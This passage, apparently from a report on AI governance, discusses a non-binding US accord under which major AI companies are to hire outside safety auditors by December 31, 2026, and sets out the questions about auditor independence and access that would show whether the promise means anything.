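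The federal government has asked for audits but not required them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that on December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

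Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they are due to hire their auditors before those standards are ready. This need not be a problem if the auditors help shape demanding standards, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm with little access and no clear test to apply.

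In early December the deadline had not yet passed, so the promise was no evidence of how any company behaves. Once the companies have named their auditors, raters can ask who pays the auditors, which records they may see and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. A company that lets its auditors see budgets and past release decisions and publish what they find will give outsiders much better evidence than one that only names its auditor.
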